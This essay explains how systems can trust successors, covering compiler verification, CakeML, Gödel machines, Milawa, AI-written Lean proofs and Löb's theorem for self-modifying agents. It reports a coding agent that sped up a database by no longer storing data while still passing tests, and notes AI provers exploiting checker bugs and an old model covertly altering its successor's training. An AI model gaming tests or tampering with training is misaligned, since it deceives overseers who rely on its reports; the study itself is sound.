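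He also recommends repeating the test for every release that developers use as a compiler. If they test only the first and last versions, a fault introduced in the source code of an intermediate version may survive in later executables even after someone removes it from the source.

### A compiler that comes with a proof

Source code can also contain accidental errors. *The verified CakeML compiler backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2011 search for errors in C compilers that found flaws in every compiler examined except the verified part of one, CompCert. A verified compiler comes with a mathematical proof that its output does what the source code specifies.

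A proof that a compiler is correct may cover only its method, not the executable that users run. *Computational Logic* (2017) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, since something still has to translate the correct compiler into machine code. If an ordinary compiler does this, its faults can introduce errors into the executable.

In 2014, Kumar, Myreen and colleagues, in *CakeML*, solved this by having a compiler compile itself inside a theorem prover, a program for building and checking formal proofs. CakeML is both the name of the compiler and the name of its programming language. In outline, they did the following:

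1. They defined the compiler as a mathematical function, *compile*, and proved that for every valid program *p*, the machine code *compile*(*p*) behaves as *p* says it should.
2. A tool turned this function into a CakeML program, *P*, and proved that *P* computes *compile*.
3. The prover worked out *compile*(*P*) by logical inference. This gave a theorem that *compile*(*P*) is one particular list of numbers, *M*.
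4. By step 1, *M* behaves as *P* says, and by step 2, *P* computes *compile*. So *M* is a correct machine-code version of the compiler.

Inference is a very slow way to run a program. For the 2019 version, Tan and colleagues report about 9 hours for step 2 and between 24 and 30 hours for step 3. Deciding which values to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots was too slow to do this way, so they used an ordinary program outside the prover and had the prover check its answer, which is far easier than finding one. An error in the outside program would not have affected the theorem's validity, because the prover would have rejected a bad answer.

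Kumar and colleagues list what a user still has to trust:

- the mathematical description of how the processor behaves
- the definition of what CakeML programs mean, if the user relies on it to understand a program
- a small amount of code that starts the compiler and passes characters in and out
- the prover, HOL4, whose soundness depends on a core of about 1,000 lines.

HOL4 is also a program, and something had to compile it. *Metamath Zero* (2019) points out that CakeML could not compile HOL4, so HOL4 still depended on another compiler. A simpler prover, Candle, did run on CakeML, but it couldn't handle much of CakeML's own proof. Another prover, Milawa, can run on a program verified in HOL4. Kumar and colleagues suggest that anyone who doubts HOL4 could run the proof through a separate checker, much like using a second compiler.

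The theorem also allows a compiled program to stop early if it runs out of memory, so it would hold even for a compiler whose programs always ran out of memory immediately. CakeML's programs don't do that, but we know this from running them, not from the theorem.

The proof also covers only one version of the compiler. CakeML can translate its successor's source code correctly, but if the developers have made a mistake in how the successor compiles programs, the translated version will have the same mistake. They have to prove the new method correct, though they can often reuse most of the old proof. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) describes a verified compiler for a different language that reuses proofs in this way. Its first few stages are new, and the rest come from CakeML, along with their proofs.

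### What carries over to neural networks

An AI company that uses one model to help build the next is in a similar position to a compiler developer. The old model may write training examples, grade answers, or write part of the training program. Everything that goes into training (the program, data, settings and random numbers) corresponds to the source code, and the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the finished network does, correspond to the executable.

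The program that trains an AI model is ordinary software. Double-compiling works as well on the compilers used to build it as on any others, and a company can make the program's builds reproducible. The training itself is much harder to check.

The biggest difference is that a neural network has no readable source that determines its behavior. Verifying that a compiler matches its source is useful because a programmer can read the source and work out what the compiler will do. Nobody can do that with a training set, even with unlimited time to read it. Training produces behavior that the data doesn't spell out, and a model can even pick up traits from another model's output when a reader would see no sign of those traits in the text. So an inspector could prove that a set of weights came from a particular training set and still know little about what the network will do.

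Training is also seldom exactly repeatable. Computers round off decimal numbers, so the order of an addition can affect the answer. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Large training runs spread their sums over many processors, which may combine the results in a different order each time. Each training step starts from the last one's result, so a tiny difference can grow until two runs have quite different weights.

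An inspector could accept weights that are close but not identical, but would have to set a margin, and a small deliberate change might fit within it. The inspector could instead ask whether two different sets of weights behave alike. Wheeler avoided that question for compilers by comparing files bit for bit, which is easy, whereas no procedure can decide in general whether two different programs always behave alike. Developers can often make training repeatable by fixing the order of every operation, although this slows training somewhat.

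But even perfectly repeatable training wouldn't be enough for double-compiling, because the successor also depends on which model wrote its training examples. The definition of C settles what a C program must do, so tcc will build the same next version of itself whichever correct compiler built it. If a company has an unrelated model rewrite the training examples, they will be different, and so will the successor's weights, even if both models are good. There is no definition of the examples a good model must write, so a mismatch isn't evidence of a fault.

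The inspector could compare the behavior of the two successors instead. This seems worth doing, since it might reveal a quirk that only one of the old models had. But AI companies train their models on much of the same internet text, and sometimes on each other's output, so two models from different companies may well have the same flaw. They are probably less independent than GCC and Intel's compiler, so agreement between them is weaker evidence.

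The lack of a definition affects CakeML's approach even sooner, because the approach starts with a proof that the compiler's output is right for every program. That proof is possible only because someone had written down what "right" means. Researchers can use the approach for parts of a model's work that have a specification, such as a sorting routine the model has written, and let a prover accept or reject the result regardless of its source.

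### Checking the record of a training run

A more modest check, called verifiable training, is still feasible. It means keeping enough evidence about a training run for someone else to confirm that it happened as described. The developer records the program, the data and its order, the settings and the random numbers, and saves the weights at regular points. The developer also publishes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector can then repeat the training from one saved set of weights to the next and compare the result with the developer's.

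Repeating only some of the stretches saves a lot of computing, but it misses rare departures from the record. Suppose there are 1,000 stretches and the inspector repeats 20 of them, chosen at random after the developer has published the hashes. If 100 of the stretches departed from the record, the chance of catching at least one is about 88%. If only one did, the chance is 2%, and the inspector would have to repeat 950 stretches to raise it to 95%.

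Ideally the inspector would use different hardware and software from the developer, in case the developer's are faulty. This works for compilers because the differences that the second compiler introduces in the first compilation disappear in the second compilation. Training has no such second stage, so if the inspector's chip rounds numbers differently, the difference stays in the weights and the results no longer match exactly. To get an exact match, the inspector has to give up some independence, unless both sides agree in advance on how every chip must round and in what order it must add.

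A successful check of the whole record would still be useful, although it would not show that the recorded data was harmless. It would rule out secret additions to the training data and changes to the weights outside the recorded process, whether a person or the old model made them.

The inspector also needs access to data and weights that companies normally keep secret. Wheeler faced the same difficulty with suppliers who won't show customers their source code, and suggested that a third party trusted by both sides could do the test. He thought that if a supplier refused even that, customers could reasonably consider it riskier than one that agreed.

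## Self-changes that require a proof

CakeML's developers have to prove each new version of their compiler correct, but nothing in the old version stops them from switching to a new one without a proof. A machine could enforce this rule itself by running a successor only after it has a proof about that successor. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a general problem solver that works this way and may rewrite any part of its own code. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Jared Davis's 2009 dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, describes Milawa, a narrower system that does work. Milawa replaces its own proof checker ten times, each time after a proof.

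### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. The solver interacts with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and can be any ordinary learning program, even a mediocre one. The proof searcher looks for useful changes to the machine's software, including the solver and the searcher itself. Each candidate change is a program, called a *switchprog*, that would overwrite some or all of the existing code.

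The searcher reasons from axioms, statements that it takes as given. They cover:

- how each instruction changes the contents of the computer's memory
- what the memory contained at the start, including all the original software
- what the designers know or assume about the environment
- which events bring reward and what each action costs
- the utility function, the quantity that the machine tries to maximize
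- the usual rules of arithmetic, probability and logic.

Software can contain a complete description of itself, although this may seem circular. Schmidhuber points out that a program can print its own code. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine also carried its own description.

The utility function is typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = E\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

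Here *s* is the machine's state, *Env* is its environment's state, *r*(τ) is the reward at step τ, *t* is the current step, and *T* is the last step.

A single bit in memory, *switchbit*, controls whether a rewrite happens. It starts at 0, and the machine can set it to 1 only after proving the following statement for some definite time *t*<sub>1</sub>:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (\mathit{switchbit}(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)] > u[s(t_1) \oplus (\mathit{switchbit}(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

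The symbol ⊕ means "with this bit changed to the given value". So the machine has to prove that it can expect more reward if it runs the *switchprog* at *t*<sub>1</sub> than if it doesn't, and it must finish the proof before *t*<sub>1</sub>. The searcher can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what it finds in memory, so it can't write an invalid proof.

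The right-hand side covers the case where the bit stays at 0 and the machine carries on with its old software for now, which includes searching for other rewrites and adopting them. The proof therefore has to show that adopting this rewrite now is better than waiting for anything the searcher would find later. This is why Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal. Hillis's sorting networks got stuck on designs that no small change could improve, whereas a Gödel machine with correct axioms will never take a small gain now if that would prevent a larger one later.

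The left-hand side also covers everything that follows the rewrite, including any later rewrites by the new software. A rewrite may even delete the proof searcher if the machine can prove that it's better off without one.

### A rewrite worked through

One of the paper's examples is a world in which the best policy is to press a lever over and over. Suppose that each press earns one unit of reward and that the machine has 100,000 steps left. Its solver wastes most of its time on unnecessary calculations and presses the lever once every 10 steps. The searcher comes up with a *switchprog* that would erase all the software and install a tiny program that presses every 2 steps, which according to the axioms is as fast as the lever can go. The installation takes 1,000 steps, during which the machine earns nothing. If it switches, it will earn

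$$\frac{100{,}000 - 1{,}000}{2} = 49{,}500$$

The old solver would earn only 10,000, but that comparison isn't enough. The machine might wait, and after *d* steps find a different *switchprog* that installs the same lever program instantly. It would then earn

$$\frac{d}{10} + \frac{100{,}000 - d}{2} = 50{,}000 - 0.4d$$

Waiting would earn more than 49,500 if *d* is less than 1,250. The machine therefore has to prove that its searcher won't produce another rewrite within the next 1,250 steps. That could be easy, because the axioms include the searcher's code. If the searcher needs at least 2,000 steps to write out any proof, waiting can't earn more than 49,200, so the condition holds and the machine switches. If an instant rewrite were 500 steps away, waiting would earn 49,800, so the condition would be false and the machine couldn't prove it from true axioms.

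### What the theorem takes for granted

Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. But consistent axioms can still be false. Suppose the lever overheats and breaks after 3,000 fast presses, and the axioms don't mention this. The same proof is still valid. The machine then earns 3,000 instead of 10,000, and it has erased the software that might have detected the problem.

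Schmidhuber would deal with an uncertain world by putting the uncertainty into the axioms, as a set of probability distributions that might describe the environment. The machine then proves that a rewrite is better on average. This helps with lever failures that the designers thought possible. But the designers still have to choose the distributions, and the proofs won't cover a failure that every distribution rules out.

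The machine also can't prove that its axioms are reliable. Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, a related result, limits what such a system can prove about a successor that reasons from the same axioms.

The utility function may also fail to describe what people want. A Gödel machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement is provably better according to the old one. Schmidhuber offers this rule in response to the worry that the machine might adopt a bogus function that promises enormous rewards. It is a good answer, but the rule also preserves any mistakes the designers made in the original function. If they reward a cleaning robot for reporting that a room is clean, the robot may keep pursuing those reports through any number of provably optimal rewrites.

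The machine might never rewrite itself, because nobody could find proofs for most useful changes. Schmidhuber accepts that it must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, but argues that humans can't do much in those cases either. That seems wrong, because people adopt improvements on evidence all the time. When computer vision researchers let programs learn the whole task, they relied on measured results. They had no theorem showing that this would work better, and nobody could have written axioms for what photographs look like. A Gödel machine could also learn from measurements if its axioms specified how past results bear on future ones, but the quality of its decisions would then depend mostly on those axioms.

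Even a short proof can take too long to find. The initial searcher tries every possible proof-writing program and gives longer programs less time. If there are ten kinds of instruction, a program of 30 instructions gets 1 part in 10<sup>30</sup> of the search time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write the proof, the search will take around 10<sup>33</sup> steps, or about 32 million years at a billion billion steps a second. Schmidhuber proves that the search is optimal up to a constant factor, but here that factor is 10<sup>30</sup>. The machine could reduce the factor by rewriting the searcher, but it would have to find the proof for that rewrite with the slow searcher it already has.

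The paper ends with the question of which theorems to supply at the start so that the proof searcher doesn't have to discover them. Later researchers mostly dropped the proof requirement instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps rewrites that do well on tests.

### How Milawa replaces its own checker

Milawa requires a much less demanding proof than the Gödel machine does. It is a theorem prover, so it has a clear standard to meet, which is to accept only statements that follow from its axioms. A new version can be checked against that standard without any axioms about the outside world.

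Designers of proof checkers face a trade-off. A simple checker is easy to trust, but it needs very long proofs. Milawa's simplest checker, for example, has no rule for turning "A or B" into "B or A". A proof has to get there like this:

1. Start with "A or B".
2. Add "not A, or A", which is always true.
3. Apply the cut rule, which takes "X or Y" and "not X, or Z" and gives "Y or Z". Here X is A, Y is B and Z is A, so the result is "B or A".

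A checker with more rules could do this in one step, but its code would be longer and more likely to contain a mistake.

Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain how Milawa gets the shorter proofs without the extra risk. It starts with the simple checker, Level 1, which takes up about 800 lines of code. A user can then define a new checker and tell Milawa to switch to it. Milawa obeys only if its current checker has accepted a proof of the fidelity claim, which is roughly

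$$\forall x:\ \mathrm{New}(x) \Rightarrow \exists p:\ \mathrm{Level1}(p) \wedge \mathrm{conclusion}(p) = \mathrm{conclusion}(x)$$

In words, whenever the new checker accepts a proof *x*, there is a Level 1 proof *p* of the same statement. Nobody has to write out *p*, which might be far too long to store. Moore explains in *Milawa* that proving *p* exists is enough. For the "B or A" rule, Davis wrote a small function that extends any Level 1 proof of "A or B" by the steps above, and proved that the result is always a valid Level 1 proof of "B or A".

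Level 2 adds 26 rules of this kind. Level 3 adds rules about equality and basic functions, and later levels add more powerful methods, such as splitting a problem into cases or repeatedly simplifying a formula. Level 11, the last, can carry out a series of these methods as a single step, so it is itself a theorem prover.

The chain holds because every level answers to Level 1:

1. Level 1 accepts a proof that Level 2 is faithful to Level 1. So anything Level 2 accepts has a Level 1 proof.
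2. Level 2 accepts a proof that Level 3 is faithful to Level 1. By step 1, this claim also has a Level 1 proof.
3. The same reasoning carries on up to Level 11.

If each level had been slightly less reliable than the one before, the losses could have added up. For example, a 1% chance of a fault at each of the ten switches would give almost a 10% chance of at least one fault by the end. Milawa avoids this because its standard of proof never changes. But any fault in Level 1 could affect every level above it.

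Davis used Level 11 to find the proofs for this chain before anyone had grounds to trust that level. A program then translated each proof into more basic steps that the level below the new checker could read. If Level 11 had made a mistake, the lower level would have rejected the translation. *A self-verifying theorem prover* therefore concludes that anyone who trusts Level 1 can trust Level 11.

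Davis and Myreen measured the benefit by building one moderately difficult proof at each level. They give its size in conses, the pairs from which the programming language Lisp builds its data.

| Level | Time to build (seconds) | Size (million conses) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed after using more than 25 GB of memory | – | – |
| 2 | 6,238 | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | 2,879 | 4,310 | 5,323 |
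| 6 | 1,482 | 426 | 2,737 |
| 9 | 167 | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | 65 | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | 8 | 27 | 163 |

The time needed to check this proof fell from almost nine hours at Level 2 to under three minutes at Level 11, although Level 10 took slightly longer than Level 9.

The fidelity claim doesn't cover speed. Davis and Myreen note that installing a checker that rejects every proof would be perfectly safe, though useless. Milawa requires a proof that the successor keeps the old standard, and leaves people to measure whether it is faster. A Gödel machine has to prove the improvement too, which is usually the harder part. Milawa's division of labor makes sense because a slow checker only wastes time, while an unsound one can let in a false theorem, from which it may be possible to prove anything.

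Because the standard is fixed, Level 11 can't prove anything that Level 1 couldn't prove with unlimited time and memory, and no level can adopt a new axiom just because it seems true. People designed all eleven levels, so Milawa isn't recursive in the sense that Pu and colleagues use.

### Down to the machine code

Since everything rests on Level 1, Davis originally kept it simple enough for people to check by reading. Davis and Myreen replaced this reading with proofs in HOL4, the prover that the CakeML team used. They proved that:

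- Milawa's logic never leads from true statements to a false one
- its kernel, the 1,700 lines of Lisp that contain Level 1 and the switching command, follows that logic
- Jitawa, a Lisp system that they wrote to run the kernel, executes it correctly.

The last part extends to 8,200 instructions of machine code. Together, the proofs give one theorem about the whole stack. Whatever the input, Milawa running on Jitawa either stops with an error message or prints only true statements. A skeptic can still doubt the operating system, and much the same things as with CakeML.

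The work turned up two small bugs in the kernel. One was a harmless omission from a table, and the other allowed definitions with malformed parameter lists. Davis and Myreen don't see how either could lead to a false theorem. Still, Davis had written the kernel to be obviously correct, many careful people had read it, and both bugs had appeared in the text of the dissertation.

All this took about four person-years, even though the program's job was unusually simple. Few developers could put that much work into ordinary software, let alone into every new version of it.

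### Proofs written by AI

The effort needed for formal verification has now fallen sharply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's Claude model, with help from the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to check for crashes. They turned each test into a formal statement that no input would cause a crash, and Claude had to prove it. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs came to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

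A checker decides whether 180 million lines of proof are valid, so no person needs to read them. Davis relied on this kind of checking when he used Level 11 to find proofs before he trusted it. An AI system could therefore write both a successor to some piece of software and the proof about it, even if its developers didn't trust the system at all.

The proofs have limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 entry points into the libraries, inputs under 64 MB, and a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. A library can also give wrong answers without crashing.

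Some recent proofs establish more about what a program does. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving rewrote the compression program zlib in Lean, a programming language and prover. The AI then proved the new version correct for every possible input. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes the main property it proved: compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the exact original.

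A program that left its input unchanged would have this property too, but it is easy to check whether the files get smaller. As with Milawa, the proof ensures that the required property holds, and measurement shows how well the program performs. Lorica suggests that proofs could speed up AI programming, because an agent can try drastic optimizations if a checker will reject any that break the required property. It also describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed the tests. If someone had thought to require a proof that the database returns whatever a user has saved, this change would have been blocked.

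Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Even a well-known theorem is easy to misstate. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> never equals c<sup>n</sup> when n is 3 or more. This version is false because Fermat meant positive whole numbers, while Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement. Xena also looked at 290 AI-proved theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code, and found that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the proof had passed the checker could easily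 have assumed so.

Long statements are harder to check. When the company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem, the statement relied on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports having met nobody who had carefully checked all of them, and considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable in mathematics, where a garbled version of a true theorem is often false and so impossible to prove. A proof is much less reassuring for software, because the usual mistake is to require too little, and a weaker requirement is easier to prove.

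The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026, a researcher working with AI published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the invalid proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, which the developers fixed within an hour of receiving a report. A mathematician would be unlikely to find such a bug by accident, but an AI system that tries many proofs and counts every accepted one as a success is much more likely to.

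Using a second checker helps, as using a second compiler does in double-compiling. One independent checker for Lean didn't have this bug. But the Lean (2026) release notes warn that a single proof could exploit one bug in Lean and an unrelated one in the other checker. The researcher demonstrated this with a bug that the second checker's developers had only just fixed.

The software beneath the checker can also have faults. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz testing the verified version of zlib, which exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the unverified software that runs Lean programs. Jitawa was built to close this gap for Milawa. Davis and Myreen expected the same task to be considerably harder for a mainstream prover, but they were writing when people still had to do most of the proving.

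## Why an agent cannot simply trust a successor that reasons as it does

Milawa can hand over to a new checker because it only has to show that everything the new checker accepts has a Level 1 proof, not that it is true. An agent that acts in the world must also conclude that the statements its successor accepts are true, which is surprisingly hard to justify.

Suppose a machine controls the valves on a chemical tank, and its goal is to never let the tank overflow. It changes a valve setting only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the change is safe. It is considering whether to approve a successor that works much faster but uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. The machine can't justify approving the successor just because the successor will always have a proof, acceptable to the machine, before it acts.

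*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of other agents very like themselves, with similar goals, which can then approve others in turn. These are called tiling agents because the design repeats like tiles on a floor. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 creates a problem for the most straightforward way of formalizing such an agent.

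### Approving choices that nobody can predict

If the machine could work out every valve setting its successor would choose, it could check each one. But then it would hardly need the successor, because it could choose those settings itself. Similarly, someone who can predict every move of a chess program can play as well as the program.

The machine therefore has to rely on the successor's choices without knowing what they will be. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls this Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Its everyday example is a person who plans a route through an unfamiliar city but not each footstep, trusting their future self with the details.

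So the machine has to reason about all the successor's actions at once. Let Safe(*b*) mean "if the successor does *b*, the tank won't overflow", and let □ mean "there is a proof that". By reading the successor's code, the machine can establish that for every action *b*:

successor does *b* → □Safe(*b*)

What it wants is:

successor does *b* → Safe(*b*)

To get from "the successor has proved *b* safe" to "*b* is safe", the agent needs □Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*) for every *b*, meaning it has to accept that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, points out that this is much more than agreeing with one judgment. The agent has to endorse every judgment the successor might make, and it can't do this even for its own reasoning.

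### Löb's theorem

Let *T* be the machine's axioms and rules of inference. The notation *T* ⊢ φ means that *T* proves the statement φ. The formula □φ is a statement in *T*'s own language meaning that φ has a proof in *T*. *T* can express this because a proof is a string of symbols, which a number can encode, and *T* includes arithmetic.

Löb's theorem is:

If *T* ⊢ □φ → φ, then *T* ⊢ φ.

So *T* can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ anyway. The theorem relies on three facts, which hold for any ordinary system that includes arithmetic:

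- (a) If *T* proves φ, then *T* also proves □φ, because it can check the proof.
- (b) *T* proves that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together give □ψ.
- (c) *T* proves □φ → □□φ, which is fact (a) stated inside *T*.

It also needs a sentence *L* that refers to itself and means "if *L* is provable, then φ". This looks like a trick, but Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a sentence in ordinary arithmetic. *T* can then prove each of these lines:

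1. *L* → (□*L* → φ), by the definition of *L*.
2. □(*L* → (□*L* → φ)), by (a).
3. □*L* → □(□*L* → φ), by (b).
4. □*L* → (□□*L* → □φ), by (b) again.
5. □*L* → □□*L*, by (c).
6. □*L* → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ. This is the assumption that proofs are trustworthy.
8. □*L* → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. *L*, because line 8 is exactly what *L* means.
10. □*L*, by (a).
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

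The same argument works for any statement φ. If the machine accepts line 7 for every statement, it can prove that 0 = 1. Accepting it only for safety claims would still be disastrous, because the machine could then prove that any setting is safe. For example, if φ is Safe(*b*), where *b* is opening every inlet valve and leaving them open, the machine can prove that *b* is safe.

People call this the Löbian obstacle. The successor may still be exactly as reliable as the machine, and an engineer looking at both may have good reason to think so. The machine can accept any proof that the successor shows it, but it can't prove in advance, within *T*, that all the proofs it will never see have true conclusions.

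The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the same three rules and become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. Many models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

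### Retreating to a weaker logic

A machine can trust a successor that uses a weaker logic than its own. Let *T*+1 be *T* with extra axioms stating that whatever *T* proves is true. A machine that reasons in *T*+1 can approve a successor that reasons in *T*. This creates no contradiction, because the extra axioms apply only to proofs in *T*, not to proofs in *T*+1. Similarly, a machine that reasons in *T*+2 can approve a successor that reasons in *T*+1.

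But each successor then has a weaker logic than its maker. If the first machine uses *T*+10, the tenth successor uses *T* and can't approve another one like itself. Starting with *T*+1,000,000 only postpones this. Logicians can define a system, *T*+ω, that trusts *T*+*n* for every whole number *n*, but its successor still has to use some particular *T*+*n*, so the chain still ends after finitely many successors. The same is true of any higher starting point.

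The later machines would also be worse at mathematics. In one well-known example, Hercules cuts heads off a branching hydra, which may grow many more after each cut. He always wins eventually, whatever order he cuts in. If *T* is ordinary arithmetic, it can prove this for hydras of any one height but not for all heights at once, while *T*+1 can prove it for all heights. Keeping to this rule would therefore defeat the purpose of self-improvement, because a machine's successors could no longer prove some of the true things it had proved itself.

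### Ways around the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless chain of agents. According to Weaver, each agent in these chains can justify activating the next, and no agent's logic falls below a fixed strength.

In one of them, the agents use systems *T*<sub>0</sub>, *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, each of which trusts the next. Without further restrictions this fails, because raising every index by one turns a *T*<sub>0</sub> proof into a *T*<sub>1</sub> proof, so *T*<sub>0</sub> ends up trusting itself and can prove anything. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore have *T*<sub>*n*</sub> trust the next system only if the number *n* doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. An agent can check this for any particular *n* but can't prove it for all of them, which blocks the conversion. Unfortunately, *T*<sub>0</sub> can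 also prove that the condition fails for some *n*, so the agent believes that ZF is contradictory, which is undesirable in a very capable machine.

The other construction is parametric polymorphism. It adds to the logic a symbol *k*, which stands for some whole number that the agent doesn't know, and this axiom:

If *k* > 0 and φ is provable, then φ is true with *k* − 1 in place of *k*.

Suppose the successor acts only after proving that the tank will be safe for the next *k* steps. When the machine considers this proof, the axiom lets it conclude only that the tank will be safe for *k* − 1 steps. But building the successor takes one step, which the machine can check directly. The machine can therefore prove that the tank will be safe for 1 + (*k* − 1) = *k* steps if it builds the successor, which is the standard it has to meet. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way.

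The axiom is harmless whatever number *k* is. If *k* is 0, the axiom never applies. If every axiom is true when *k* is 5, then everything provable is also true when *k* is 5, which is what the new axiom requires when *k* is 6. The same reasoning covers every number, so people can see that the guarantee holds for as many steps as they like. But the machine can't prove that *k* is greater than 0, so for all it can prove, the guarantee might cover nothing. It also isn't clear what it would mean for an agent to believe something about *k*.

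Fallenstein and Kumar developed another version, called model polymorphism, in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), using the HOL4 prover. A model of a logic is a collection of mathematical objects for which all the logic's axioms are true, so anything the logic proves is also true in the model. HOL4 can't prove that its own logic has a model unless it assumes that a large cardinal, a certain kind of enormous set, exists. With that assumption, a step from □φ to φ is valid, provided that φ means the same inside the model and outside it. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals to cover a chain of successors. This version has the advantage of running in a real prover, but the agent has to take on trust axioms that standard set theory can't prove.

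Weaver suggests a simpler restriction, letting the second agent think but not act. The machine could keep its proof checker and its control of the valves, and let successors replace only the part that searches for proofs. It would then see each proof before anything happened, so it would never have to endorse unseen ones. CakeML's developers did much the same when they let an untrusted program choose storage slots and had the prover check the answer. This looks like the most practical option, but the old checker must still approve every action, so a successor can't act faster than the checker can process its proofs, or for reasons the checker can't verify.

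### The procrastination paradox

It is possible to avoid contradiction and still trust successors too much. Suppose an agent's only goal is that somebody presses a button, at any time. Each day it hands over to a successor with the same goal. The agent might reason like this:

1. Tomorrow's agent will make sure that the button gets pressed, either by pressing it or by leaving it to a later agent that will.
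2. So the button will get pressed even if today's agent does nothing.
3. So today's agent can do nothing.

Tomorrow's agent and every agent after it reason the same way, so no agent ever presses the button, even though each is certain that someone will.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a version with probabilities. Let *b*<sub>*i*</sub> be the probability that agent *i* or a later agent presses the button. Agent *i* must press it if *b*<sub>*i*+1</sub> is less than 1, and otherwise may press or not. If some *b*<sub>*i*</sub> were less than 1, *b*<sub>*i*+1</sub> would be too, because *b*<sub>*i*</sub> also covers the later agents. Agent *i* would then have to press the button, making *b*<sub>*i*</sub> equal to 1, which is a contradiction. So every *b*<sub>*i*</sub> must be 1. But this doesn't require any particular agent to press, so it is consistent for none of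 them to do so.

In the discussion below that post, one reader objected that the reasoning is an induction with no starting point. If the chain has a last agent, that agent can't pass the task on and has to press the button. Penalizing delay also helps, because if pressing the button is worth 1% less each day, it is better to press it today than tomorrow. Another reader found it hard to care about a problem that needs infinitely many agents.

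Infinite chains are artificial, but the same mistake is easy to make in a chain with no fixed end. An AI company could make it by leaving an expensive safety review to the next model because that model will be better at reviewing. Demski and Garrabrant see the paradox as the opposite danger to the one Löb's theorem poses. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning become inconsistent, while agents that trust them for no reason tend to be consistent but wrong.

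### Probabilities instead of proofs

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which is about proof, doesn't hold for probabilities. An agent can therefore be 99.9% sure of its successor's conclusions without contradiction. But an early probabilistic logic by Christiano and colleagues still lets an agent put off acting forever.

A more basic problem with ordinary probability theory is that it assumes a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such a reasoner would gain nothing from a faster successor, because it would already know everything the successor could prove.

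Garrabrant and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their method works like a betting market in mathematical statements, where a statement's price is the probability the method currently assigns to it. Prices change as the method calculates more. No trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. For example, the price of "this far-off digit of π is a 7" should be about 10% until the method has had time to compute the digit. If a sentence states that its own price is below 50%, its price settles near 50%, whereas a proof system would run into paradox. The method also learns to trust its later prices over its present ones.

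This is a much better account of self-trust than a rule that leads to 0 = 1. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its early prices can be almost anything. It also deals only with beliefs, so an agent still needs a way to turn those into decisions.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, work on the decisions. They define trust by preference. An agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that later self when given the chance. Many agents fail this test for reasons that have nothing to do with proof. Suppose someone who can predict the agent perfectly is about to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, he will ask the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he will pay the agent $100, but only if he predicts that it would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

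$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100) = 45$$

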